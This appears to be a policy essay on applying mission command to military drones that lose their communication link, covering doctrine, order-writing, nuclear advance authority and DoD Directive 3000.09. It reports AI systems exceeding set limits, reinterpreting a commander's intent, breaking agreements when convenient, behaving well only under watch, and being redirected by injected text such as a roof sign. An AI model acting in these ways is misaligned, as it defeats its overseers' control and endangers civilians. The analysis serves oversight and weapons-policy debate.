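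Steinmetz's decision to leave his assigned roads fails the German test for changing a mission, because he had clear orders, nothing fundamental had changed, and he could have asked. There is no sign that he misunderstood the plan, but he was pursuing a different goal from Moltke's. The biographical article *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz* explains that he took an order to clear the roads for Prince Friedrich Karl's Second Army as an attempt to push him, a humbler comrade, out of the fighting.

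The division commander made a different kind of mistake. He wanted to beat the French army, as Moltke did, but he misjudged what was in front of him. Better reconnaissance might have corrected that, but it would have made no difference to Steinmetz. From a distance, the two men's decisions would have looked much the same, since both sent Prussian troops forward sooner than planned. Steinmetz led his army for more than a month after Spicheren, until the king removed him in September after a costly attack at Gravelotte and further quarrels with Friedrich Karl.

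### Is mission command practised, and does it suit every task?

General Stephen Townsend, a senior US Army leader, acknowledged that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Critics blame peacetime routine, in which mandatory training and paperwork leave junior leaders little to decide. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, reports that the college's students identified bureaucracy on home bases as one of the obstacles to mission command. The US Air Force concedes that it has operated centrally for decades while its doctrine praised decentralisation. Officers who have never made decisions in training are unlikely to make good ones when their unit loses contact.

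The Army responded in part by rewriting its doctrine. The US Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* explains that "mission command" had referred to a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems, and that the Army limited the term to the philosophy in 2019. The clearer wording probably helps, but it doesn't reduce the paperwork.

*The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that delegation is one way to command among several, and that doctrine has turned it into a creed. Hill and Niemi think the person who best understands the situation should decide, whether that is an officer at the front or a staff officer far away. Armies have also succeeded without delegation. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because soldiers kept formation and did not improvise. Modern sensors often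 show a distant headquarters things that troops on the spot can't see. Most junior officers are of middling ability and some are fools, so not all of them will make brilliant use of freedom.

They also apply the argument to machines. If a large group of robots coordinates itself at machine speed, a junior officer nearby can't intervene usefully, so meaningful human control moves up to higher headquarters. That may be right while the links hold, but once the links fail, higher headquarters can't intervene either, and any discretion is left to the machines.

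Defenders reply that the doctrine already allows for much of this. The US Army's definition calls for decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation", and the Army recommends tighter control for operations that need close timing, such as river crossings and air assaults. The Air Force excludes nuclear operations and some cyber and space operations from decentralised execution. It also describes the harm excessive control can do. In December 1972 Strategic Air Command, whose Nebraska headquarters was organised for nuclear war, planned most of the B-52 raids on North Vietnam in detail. Successive formations approached Hanoi from the same direction at the same altitude, and crews could not take evasive action on the bomb run. The enemy shot down or damaged 24 bombers. Returning crews knew what was wrong, but headquarters would not listen to them.

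The two sides disagree less about lost links than their argument suggests. Hill and Niemi accept that mission command suits units cut off from higher oversight. They offer four questions for deciding which level should have control: how and how quickly decisions arise, how complex the problems are, how difficult communication is, and what failure would mean politically. When the link is down, communication is impossible, which favours letting the unit on the spot decide. But the possible consequences of a strike on civilians favour a decision at a higher level.

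### Human and machine subordinates

Mission command depends heavily on the subordinate's judgment and understanding of the order. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes that the seven principles suit autonomous weapons and that trust is the most important of them. A machine that acts with little human oversight would need much more testing before commanders could trust it. He also suggests that a person's spoken reply and body language are better evidence of understanding than a green light on a machine. His monograph predates current language models, which can restate an order in their own words and propose a plan, as Sherman did, but a good restatement is still weak evidence of what a machine will do later.

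Michael's principles leave out some of the older restraints on people. Armies can trust officers who are out of contact partly because those officers have trained together for years, are subject to the law, have a conscience and a reputation, and can expect punishment if they abuse their freedom. Machines have some counterpart to each of these, though often a poor one.

Common training has the closest equivalent in drones. All drones with the same software have the same training, so a replacement that joins an hour before take-off will respond much like the others, whereas the 5th Battle Squadron was unfamiliar with Beatty's methods. Engineers can also run the software through thousands of simulated missions, far more than an officer could experience in a career. But identical machines tend to make the same mistakes, and they have trained with one another rather than with the people they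 serve. A drone that has learned to recognise vehicles from photographs lacks the background knowledge that made "go help Americans" a usable order. A large language model has picked up much of that knowledge from human writing, but a model small enough to run on a cheap drone may have much less of it.

The law sets limits on soldiers that no commander can remove. German soldiers, as Sonnenberger notes, must disobey an order to commit a crime. Programmers can build firm limits into a drone too, for example by preventing it from firing near any hospital on its map, and it will not break them out of panic or revenge. Other legal duties are harder to program. An attacker must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a map can't settle that. Courts also can't punish a drone. A human subordinate and the commander can both be held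 responsible for an unlawful killing, but when the subordinate is a machine, only the people who built, approved and sent it can be held responsible, and some of them may not have foreseen what it would do.

Conscience can stop a soldier from doing something terrible that orders allow, though it also fails, sometimes in whole units at once. Developers might be able to train a similar reluctance into a drone, which could also wait longer before firing than a frightened soldier because it has no life to protect. But nobody can yet reliably tell how far a trained reluctance extends beyond the examples used in training. A soldier who has never seen a launcher surrounded by villagers still knows what villagers are and why their deaths matter, whereas a drone that avoids shooting at people in its test images may have learned something much narrower.

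Reputation does not always restrain an officer, and Steinmetz's concern for his own was part of the problem. A drone has no career to advance and no rival to beat to the battlefield. It can also keep a fuller record of its decisions than any officer does, which gives commanders a basis for trusting it. Michael cites a survey in which military personnel who direct air strikes trusted drones less than crewed aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more willing to prefer them. But officers behave better partly because they know that colleagues will remember what they did, and a drone's record has no such effect on the drone. A software update can also make that record a poor guide to how the drone will behave the next day.

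The penalties that developers use in training resemble punishment in that they discourage unwanted behaviour, but they change the software before the mission, while a court martial influences officers because they expect it afterwards. A drone operating alone probably doesn't expect punishment. If its model had learned to behave well only when somebody was checking, losing the link would remove that restraint when nobody could correct it. Fear of punishment also has drawbacks. The US Air Force warns that commanders who expect blame for events beyond their control tend to keep authority to themselves, and fear can lead people to hide mistakes. A drone without that fear has no such reason to hide its mistakes, although the people responsible for it might.

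The Army's rule is that a subordinate in doubt should act if the action fits the commander's intent. This makes sense for an officer whose judgement the commander knows and whose restraints do not depend on the radio. For a drone, it would be safer to apply the rule only to actions that somebody can later correct. A drone in doubt could follow the launcher along the track, but it should not fire.

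## Writing an order a machine can carry out alone

A drone that has lost its link will follow a launcher and hold its fire only if someone put that rule in its order or software beforehand. The Pentagon wants commanders to write such orders in everyday language. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, announced a $100 million prize for software that directs vehicles through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", as Davidovic notes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). The programme has since advanced and is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Once the link fails, that operator can no longer correct an order the machine has misread.

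### The parts of an order

Commander's intent includes the purpose and the desired end state, and can also include key tasks, which the US Army defines as the main things the force as a whole has to do, such as holding a particular hill. The end state can cover civilians and terrain as well as the two forces. A machine working alone also needs priorities among its tasks, prohibitions, and limits on where and when it can act.

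The purpose helps a drone work out whether a task is still worth doing, if its software can reason about purposes. The drone stops when it reaches the end state, so the end state has to be something it can check with its own sensors. It can't confirm that "the forest is clear", but it can confirm that "the camera has covered 95 percent of the forest", although a launcher under thick netting could still be there.

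Orders for soldiers can be short because soldiers are trained to fill in what an order leaves out. Whoever writes an order for a drone has to know what its software can fill in.

The parts of an order can also conflict. A points system can settle these conflicts, but it may allow a prohibited action. If the software gets 10 points for each launcher it finds and loses 50 for flying too close to houses, finding six launchers outweighs one breach. A strict ranking prevents this, because the software first discards every action that breaks a prohibition and then compares the rest. But this may rule out every action. If smoke drives a drone out of its area and the only way out passes the houses, every move breaks a rule, so the order also needs a last resort.

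### A drone that searches and reports

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the academy's Army Cyber Institute proposes that drones carry part of a commander's intent. He bases the proposal on key tasks because software can handle a definite task more easily than a general purpose. In his example, a ground unit wants to find enemy equipment for its artillery to hit.

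Before launch, the unit loads the drone with a list of the equipment to look for, ranked by importance, and a set of areas where it might be. When jamming cuts the link, the drone switches to these tasks and flies to the areas in sequence. If the enemy has jammed satellite navigation too, it estimates its position from motion sensors and a map it builds as it goes. In each area, image-recognition software checks the camera's view against the list. When it finds a match, the drone calculates the object's map position. It then flies towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it can send its report. The operator gives it the same tasks again or new ones.

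The calculation is simple trigonometry. From a height of 100 metres, an object seen 30 degrees below the horizontal is about 173 metres away along the ground (100 / tan 30°). An error of two degrees in the camera angle changes that distance by 13 to 15 metres, and any error in the drone's own position adds to that. The delay while the drone flies back can cause a far larger error. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes three minutes to cover 3.6 km, and a launcher driving at 30 km/h will have moved 1.5 km by then.

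Corbett delegates the search to the drone but not the attack, so it never needs permission to fire. He acknowledges that other units would probably use lethal force based on the coordinates it provides. He thinks the necessary components exist but no single military drone combines them. For example, software can already turn written intent into tasks, but little of that research has had a military focus.

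The proposal is convincing for this narrow job because people have named the places and objects in advance, leaving the drone little to interpret. But it gives little guidance for cases the tasks don't cover. If the drone finds the least important item on its list in the first area, it could return to report it or look for the most important item in the second. Corbett gives no rule for this choice, and a ranking of the equipment does not settle it.

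### A vehicle that exceeds its limit

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want machines to work from a broader statement of intent. They separate command (deciding what a mission should achieve and at what risk) from control (directing how it happens from moment to moment). People would keep command, while the machine would take over much of the control. They illustrate this with a fictional casualty evacuation.

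A soldier needs surgery immediately, but enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered track, and a slow route that hides it well. The commander chooses the track and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It confirms the mission, the route and the main limits in a "back brief", then sets off with the unconscious soldier.

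Dry ground throws up dust, so the vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends the commander a message, detects that it wasn't delivered, and takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the message while the vehicle is partway through the detour, and approves the detour.

On a 40-minute journey, a 5 percent delay is two minutes and a 7 percent delay is two minutes 48 seconds. Few people would object to the vehicle exceeding its limit by 48 seconds to save a life. But the order required the vehicle to notify the commander and did not specify whether it should wait for an answer. It is also unclear whether the detour's 7 percent includes the earlier slowdown. If it doesn't, the total delay is 9 or 10 percent.

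Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human team. The vehicle relaxed a limit that stood in the way of the purpose because it couldn't ask for permission. A drone that applied the same reasoning to its weapons lock could fire because nobody was there to stop it. An order should therefore state which limits a machine may stretch when it gets no answer, and how far. For example, the evacuation order could have allowed a delay of up to 15 percent when the vehicle got no answer, while a weapons lock should allow no exception.

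The paper concludes that most principles of mission command can apply to machines in some form, a more optimistic view than that of an earlier assessment it cites. The writers chose how their story ends, so it can explain their idea but isn't evidence that a real vehicle would behave this way. They accept that, in real use, people would have to encode the intent, limits and possible actions in a form a machine can process.

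### Why every order has gaps

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do and receive in every possible circumstance, but people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. They argue that the same problem affects reward functions, the scoring rules developers use to train some AI systems. It also applies to orders.

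People can't foresee every case, and covering even the foreseeable ones soon becomes impractical. An order with a separate entry for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining or whether people are present, would need more than a million entries (2²⁰). There are also some facts the machine can't check. A rule about villagers is of limited use to a drone whose camera can't distinguish them from a launch crew.

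Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, or to let a court decide. Similarly, a controller may send out a drone with a brief order and plan to send corrections later. If the link fails, the controller cannot send them, and no court can rule in time. An order for a drone that may lose its link therefore needs to cover more situations than an order for a drone under constant supervision.

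People fill gaps in their instructions by drawing on shared norms. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and earns a reward for each box. If a vase is later placed in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, because law and custom add an implied term to the contract, and because they could lose money, their job or their reputation by breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust form of alignment will need machines that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action when choosing what to do.

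They do not propose giving the machine a fixed list of values, because the right answer depends on the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, the vase hardly matters, unless it is sacred to them. Shared norms probably fill fewer gaps in an order in war than in a warehouse. The villagers and the army that sent the drone may disagree about what it should be allowed to do over the villagers' fields, so its order should settle as many of those questions as possible.

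### Can ordinary language carry an order?

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone argues that everyday language is unsuitable for commanding machines in high-stakes work. An instruction in a programming language has one meaning, and the programmer has to supply everything the computer needs. Many everyday words have several meanings, and speakers rely on listeners to fill in the rest from context. If a drone is told to "search the fields by the village and leave if people are there", "there" could mean the fields or the village, and "leave" could mean leave the fields or end the mission.

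Armies have long suffered from vague orders. At Balaclava in 1854, the British commander ordered his cavalry to stop the Russians from carrying away "the guns". He meant the captured British guns he could see from his hilltop, but the cavalry's commander in the valley could not see them, and the Light Brigade charged different guns with terrible losses. Freestone cites the charge as a classic case of a vague order. Standard formats and reading messages back reduce such mistakes, but people still leave a lot unstated, such as the wish to avoid casualties.

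Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hostile text passes for a command, because they receive instructions and information in the same form. A drone whose model can read writing in camera images might, in principle, mistake a sign on a roof for an order, with nobody in contact to notice. Freestone would keep such systems out of battlefield decisions, and expects the models to improve but the language to stay as it is.

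One reply is that precise code has gaps too, because a programming language makes instructions unambiguous but doesn't ensure that programmers write every instruction the machine needs. The Fire Scout helicopter that flew towards Washington, for example, was running ordinary software.

It is more practical to interpret the order before take-off. A language model could turn the commander's words into coordinates, times and tasks, and display them for the commander to correct. The drone would then carry only the corrected version. Freestone recommends structured formats and back briefs as partial remedies, but warns that they take time and reduce flexibility. This approach would have settled what "there" meant in the example above, but would not have helped with a fallen tree that nobody had thought of.

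Machines may also be better at supplying missing context than Freestone allows. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time, and large language models 88 percent. About two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and the rest from the wording of the particular contract. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models' accuracy fell to about 60 percent.

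This suggests that people writing orders should focus on whatever is unusual about a mission. A capable model can probably infer that a drone should avoid a crowd, but not that villagers use the quarry as a shelter. The result may not fully apply to drones, because a contract contains far more text than a field order and a small onboard model may do worse.

An agent may also predict a term and then fail to keep to it. In the tests in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents left out contingencies they could have written into their agreements, and broke the agreements when that was convenient. If the central controller is itself a language model, it could leave contingencies out of the order, and the field unit could break the order when that is convenient.

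### When a machine reworks the intent

Davidovic raises a problem that clearer wording would not solve. She discusses language-model agents that combine battlefield information and help manage operations. Such an agent breaks a commander's goal into smaller ones, then reorders or replaces them when circumstances change, for example after a communications blackout. In her view, the agent thereby re-conceives the commander's intent. A rule about when to consult a person gives limited protection if the language model also interprets that rule.

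A drone with a capable onboard model could do the same. "Stop the launchers from firing" might become "keep this launcher in view", then "avoid being shot down while watching it", and finally "stay low behind the nearest houses". Each step seems reasonable, but the last could draw fire onto the village. Similarly, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes how people delegate in casual language, and how agents with no history of working with them tend to interpret their permissions broadly.

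Davidovic's test is whether human judgement forms part of the explanation for what happened. People exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, but she argues that an agent that keeps revising its goals can take the outcome too far from anything they decided. She says people could not supervise such an agent because only another AI system could keep up. She compares a person who approves the final strike to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer withheld an alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

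The test is good, though it doesn't rule out every order that leaves room for interpretation. Armies want officers to rework their tasks when the situation changes. If Corbett's drone searches a quarry because a person listed it, that person's judgement explains most of what the drone does, but it explains much less if a drone has spent an hour pursuing goals it set for itself.

The safeguards Davidovic recommends include parts of the control software that no language model interprets. On a drone, ordinary code could hold the weapons lock and the area limits, and block any command that would break them, whatever smaller goals the model had formed. This works for things that code can measure, such as position and time, but not for an order like "do not endanger the villagers", which still depends on the model's judgement.

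### An order for the four drones

The following order is for the four drones searching for missile launchers. Its distances and times are illustrative. Ordinary code would enforce the weapons lock and the limits.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the missile launchers so that our forces can stop them from firing, without harming villagers. |
| End state | The controller has a record of every launcher in the three areas and a map of the ground the drones have covered. All four drones are at the collection point. |
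| Key tasks | 1. Search: drone 1 takes the quarry, drones 2 and 3 the forest, drone 4 the fields. 2. Photograph any launcher, follow it for up to two minutes, and record its position, its heading and the time. 3. Send the record. If the link is down, fly back towards the launch point until you can send it, then resume the search. |
| Priorities | Recording and reporting a launcher come before searching for another. |
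| Prohibitions | Keep weapons locked while the link is down. Do not fly within 200 metres of a house. |
| Area | Stay inside your area except to travel or report. You may follow a launcher that leaves your area for up to 1 km. |
| Time | Ten minutes after losing the link, stop searching and go to the collection point. You may take two more minutes to finish task 2 or 3. |
| Conflicts | Prohibitions come first, then limits of area and time, then priorities. If no permitted action remains, climb and hold position. |

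The order already contains a conflict, because some of the fields lie within 200 metres of houses. Drone 4 resolves it by following the ranking, so it leaves that strip unsearched. Its map shows the controller where to look later.

The first gap in the order appears at minute 14, when a drone over the forest detects a launcher on the track 600 metres outside its area. The order allows a drone to follow a launcher that leaves the area, but this one may never have been inside. A drone that applies the order literally photographs the launcher from the edge of the forest and flies back to report it. If the launcher then drives off, the controller knows where it was but not which direction it took.

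A drone that interprets the order by its intent would infer that the allowance is meant to stop launchers from escaping across a boundary, and that it doesn't matter where this launcher started. It would follow the launcher for two minutes and bring back a much more useful report. However, the order doesn't include the reason for the boundary. Crossing it does no harm if the planners only wanted to divide up the work, but the drone may be destroyed if friendly artillery is about to fire on the ground beyond it. The US Army has commanders attach a purpose to each key task to help subordinates make decisions, and a short reason for each limit would help a drone in the same way.

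The second gap is that the order has no instruction to report people, such as those standing beside the launcher. Task 2 requires only a position, a heading and a time. A drone that follows the order literally would send those details with a photograph in which the people are a few pixels high. Like the police officer in Davidovic's comparison, it would leave out the most important fact. An artillery crew in a hurry might then act on the coordinates without studying the picture.

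A machine that interprets the order by its intent would probably mention the people, because the purpose includes not harming villagers. But it might also classify them as the launch crew and leave them out, or withhold the launcher's position to prevent a strike, which would take the decision away from the controller. Adding one line to the order would address both risks: "Report everyone within 100 metres of a launcher, and do not guess who they are."

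Planners could look for such gaps before take-off by running the order through many simulated missions, once read literally and once read for intent. Where the two readings lead to different actions, a person can decide which is right and add a line to the order. Mistakes that both readings produce are harder to find, and someone has to look for them by checking the results against what the commander wants.

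## Authority to use force granted before the link fails

The order for the four drones keeps their weapons locked while the link is down. A commander who wants them to be able to fire anyway has to give them advance authority before take-off. Advance authority is permission, granted beforehand, to take a serious action if stated conditions are met. Governments with nuclear weapons have worked on this problem for decades, because an enemy's first strike could kill the people who must authorize retaliation.

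### Always and never

The American political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), calls the central difficulty of controlling nuclear weapons the "always/never" problem. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to go off otherwise, whether through an accident, a theft or an officer acting alone. Measures that help with one goal tend to harm the other. A lock that stops a rogue colonel also stops a loyal one whose code never arrives. The colonel can ask for the code while the link works, but once it fails, whether the weapon can be used depends on what the designers assumed a loss of contact would mean.

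In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the use of nuclear weapons without his specific approval in certain emergencies, and by the end of 1959 some senior commanders had written instructions. These covered cases such as a nuclear attack on the United States that left no time for the president to decide. Eisenhower's officials expected an attack to disrupt communications, so a commander who couldn't reach the president could still act. But losing contact did not prove there had been an attack, and the instructions warned against assuming the authority through accident or misinformation. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if a fault at either end of the line kept him from reaching the president.

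In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Such a weapon will not arm until someone enters a code that higher authority controls, so it stays unusable if the code never arrives. But an enemy could then disable the weapons by killing everyone with access to the codes. One remedy is to protect the link. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force kept a command post in the air at all times, with a general or admiral aboard who could pass on launch orders if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed.

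Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that Strategic Air Command had defeated the locks on its Minuteman missiles by setting the codes to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, officers who feared losing contact more than an unauthorised launch had in effect restored advance authority to launch without telling the president.

British prime ministers write a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four ballistic missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. The options reportedly include telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement or to join an allied navy. If communications go silent, the crew investigate, and according to the historian Peter Hennessy their checks have included whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The letter grants no authority until the commander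 is satisfied that nobody is left to ask, and it may forbid retaliation.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, treated lost communication as one of several conditions for transferring launch authority. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as ground shocks and flashes of light, and checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that, in flight, broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a version without the duty officers, but the leadership did not adopt it.

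Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether a radar warning is false. This is a good argument for advance authority in general, but only if the conditions for using force are hard to meet by mistake.

### How much silence proves

A single condition, such as a lost link, is seldom enough to justify using force, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000, and that an attack always cuts the link. Suppose the link also fails for ordinary reasons on 1 in 100 of the other days. Over 100,000 days, attacks would cut the link 100 times and ordinary faults would cut it 999 times. A commander who hears nothing should therefore put the chance of an attack at 100 in 1,099, or about 9 percent.

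Sensors could be added that detect every real attack but give a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. If false alarms are unrelated to ordinary link failures, only about 0.1 of the 999 harmless silences would coincide with one. Silence and an alarm together would then mean an attack more than 99.9 percent of the time. The figure would be much lower if one harmless event could cause both, such as an earthquake that breaks cables and shakes the sensors. The alarm would then add very little evidence of an attack.

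Something like this happened to the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American warships had found it near Cuba and were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo. Its batteries were low, the heat inside was extreme and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later recalled that Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, happened to be aboard and helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

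Savitsky had lost radio contact and heard explosions, much the same signs that Perimeter would later look for. The American ships caused both by keeping the submarine underwater, where it could not use its main radio, and dropping the charges. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the message apparently never reached the submarines.

Accounts of the incident conflict. Some place the dangerous moment just after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired flares. Other Soviet officers have doubted that Savitsky was close to firing. Some officers say that only Moscow could release the torpedo, while others recall spoken instructions that seemed to permit its use if the Americans holed the hull. Whatever the written rule was, officers on the same mission disagreed about what they could do on their own authority, and the torpedo had no coded lock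 to prevent unauthorized use.

Arkhipov is often praised for his calm, but chance also played a part. He was the brigade's chief of staff, and the other submarines in the group had no one in that role aboard. A drone might have a second program to check the first, but if both use the same camera and training examples, they may well make the same mistake.

### Conditions for passing authority down

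Conventional forces delegate less destructive powers in a similar way, through what the US Air Force calls conditions-based authorities. A commander lists beforehand which decisions pass to a subordinate and what has to happen first, such as losing contact with higher headquarters. For example, the commander of an isolated island airfield might be allowed to launch defensive patrols after six hours without contact. A useful grant would also specify which aircraft the commander could use, how far they could go and when the authority would return to headquarters.

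Authority granted in advance works best when the subordinate has staff who can check whether the condition for using it has been met. They can try another radio, ask a neighbouring base or look at the sky. Software that has only a timer can't make these checks.

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did not need to ask anyone because they had standing permission to shoot at such missiles in self-defence.

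The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could speak to battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and did not receive the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

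The crew also sent an electronic request for identification, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the aircraft did not reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted way of asking. The crew therefore lacked both information from their own side and a reply from the aircraft, and each gap made the other more dangerous.

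The crew were allowed to fire only at missiles attacking the battery, although the computer's criteria for identifying such a missile were broad. Its programmers had based these on the many types in use around the world, but the board thought they should have used the much smaller threat from Iraq. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on general threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

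A rule that forbade the battery to fire without its data link would have saved the Tornado, but it would also have left the crew defenceless against a real missile. The inquiry points to tighter criteria and a few more seconds before firing as a better remedy, which would have made a mistake less likely while keeping the authority to fire in self-defence. For a machine with advance authority, how it decides whether something falls within the written limits on what it may attack therefore matters more than the limits themselves.

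### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense has issued two versions of Directive 3000.09, the source of the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons given earlier. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had an explicit rule for lost links. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) dropped that rule and added new limits.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected | No equivalent rule |
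| Time | The weapon completes engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators | The same |
| Area | No limit stated | The weapon also keeps to a geographic area, and to other environmental and operational constraints, consistent with those intentions |
| If the weapon can't keep to the limits | It ends the engagement or seeks further operator input before continuing | It ends the engagement or obtains further operator input before continuing |
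| Confidence required | Testing and training "ensure" this behaviour | Testing and training give "sufficient confidence" in it |

The missing rule matters less than it seems, because a drone that begins to choose its own targets when its link fails is an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definitions, even if it is semi-autonomous the rest of the time. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Under the older version, designs that broke the rule also went to senior officials, so neither version banned them outright. However, engineers lost a plain requirement that they could test by switching off the radio.

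The change from "seeks" to "obtains" helps because a drone with a dead link could seek input by sending a message that nobody receives. Since it can't obtain input, it must end the engagement if it can no longer keep within its limits. As long as it stays within them, the directive does not require it to stop merely because the link has failed.

Whether the four drones' design needs the senior review depends largely on what the operator selects. If a person picks out one launcher from a photograph and the link fails while a drone is diving towards it, the drone can finish the attack as a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive also lets an operator select a particular formation of tanks as a target group, but not a general class such as a model of tank. A drone told to attack "any launcher in the quarry" would therefore be choosing targets itself, and its design would need the review.

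An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can skip the review if it defends a crewed base or ship against a sudden attack and fires at equipment rather than people. The 2023 version extends this exception to the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed boats. But an operator must still be able to stop a supervised weapon when something has failed, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The exception therefore seems hard to apply to a boat that keeps defending itself after losing its only link to an operator.

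The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although another part of the directive still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, contains a provision drafted for the US Code that would require the defence secretary to give notice of these waivers. Somebody outside the department would then at least know how often the review is waived for urgent need.

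### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 the White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. No new text appears to be public. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which cites material consulted as late as 22 November, found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had made the update. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some of the new rules may never be published.

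The memorandum says that AI for national security must be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A drone does not meet that definition while its link is down. The memorandum also asks for "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Developers can shape that behaviour before take-off. If the revised directive permits more independent weapons, it will have to explain how much steerability can make up for lost control, and how to measure it.

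Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) fears that a hurried revision could weaken testing or human judgement and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also warns that an ally might respond to such an incident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which gives an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that was fielded too soon. He asks whether the department has studied this risk, whether it has briefed allies about autonomous weapons crossing their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office for such weapons, has staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

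His point about manipulation applies especially to lost links. If a drone gains authority to fire when its link fails, an enemy with a jammer can choose when that happens. The enemy could wait until the drone is over a refugee column or an allied convoy that resembles its target. Conditions for advance authority should therefore include at least one that the enemy can't easily bring about, such as a person's decision before launch to switch the authority on for that flight.

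There is also a serious case for moving faster. The White House argues that bureaucracy under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while rivals built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It expects AI to protect American troops and make strikes precise enough to harm fewer civilians. Jamming strengthens the military case because it blocks any attack that needs live permission. According to Vincent, the mission approved for the new Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper weapons. The command's planners were due to consult Congress about its powers by the end of December 2026.

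Gallego's concern applies even to precise weapons, because a drone can accurately hit the wrong target, as the Patriot battery did. The Pentagon can buy drones quickly without rushing to grant them authority to use force. It could field thousands with their weapons locked whenever the link is down, learn from their records what they would have attacked, and later relax the lock for the cases they handled well.

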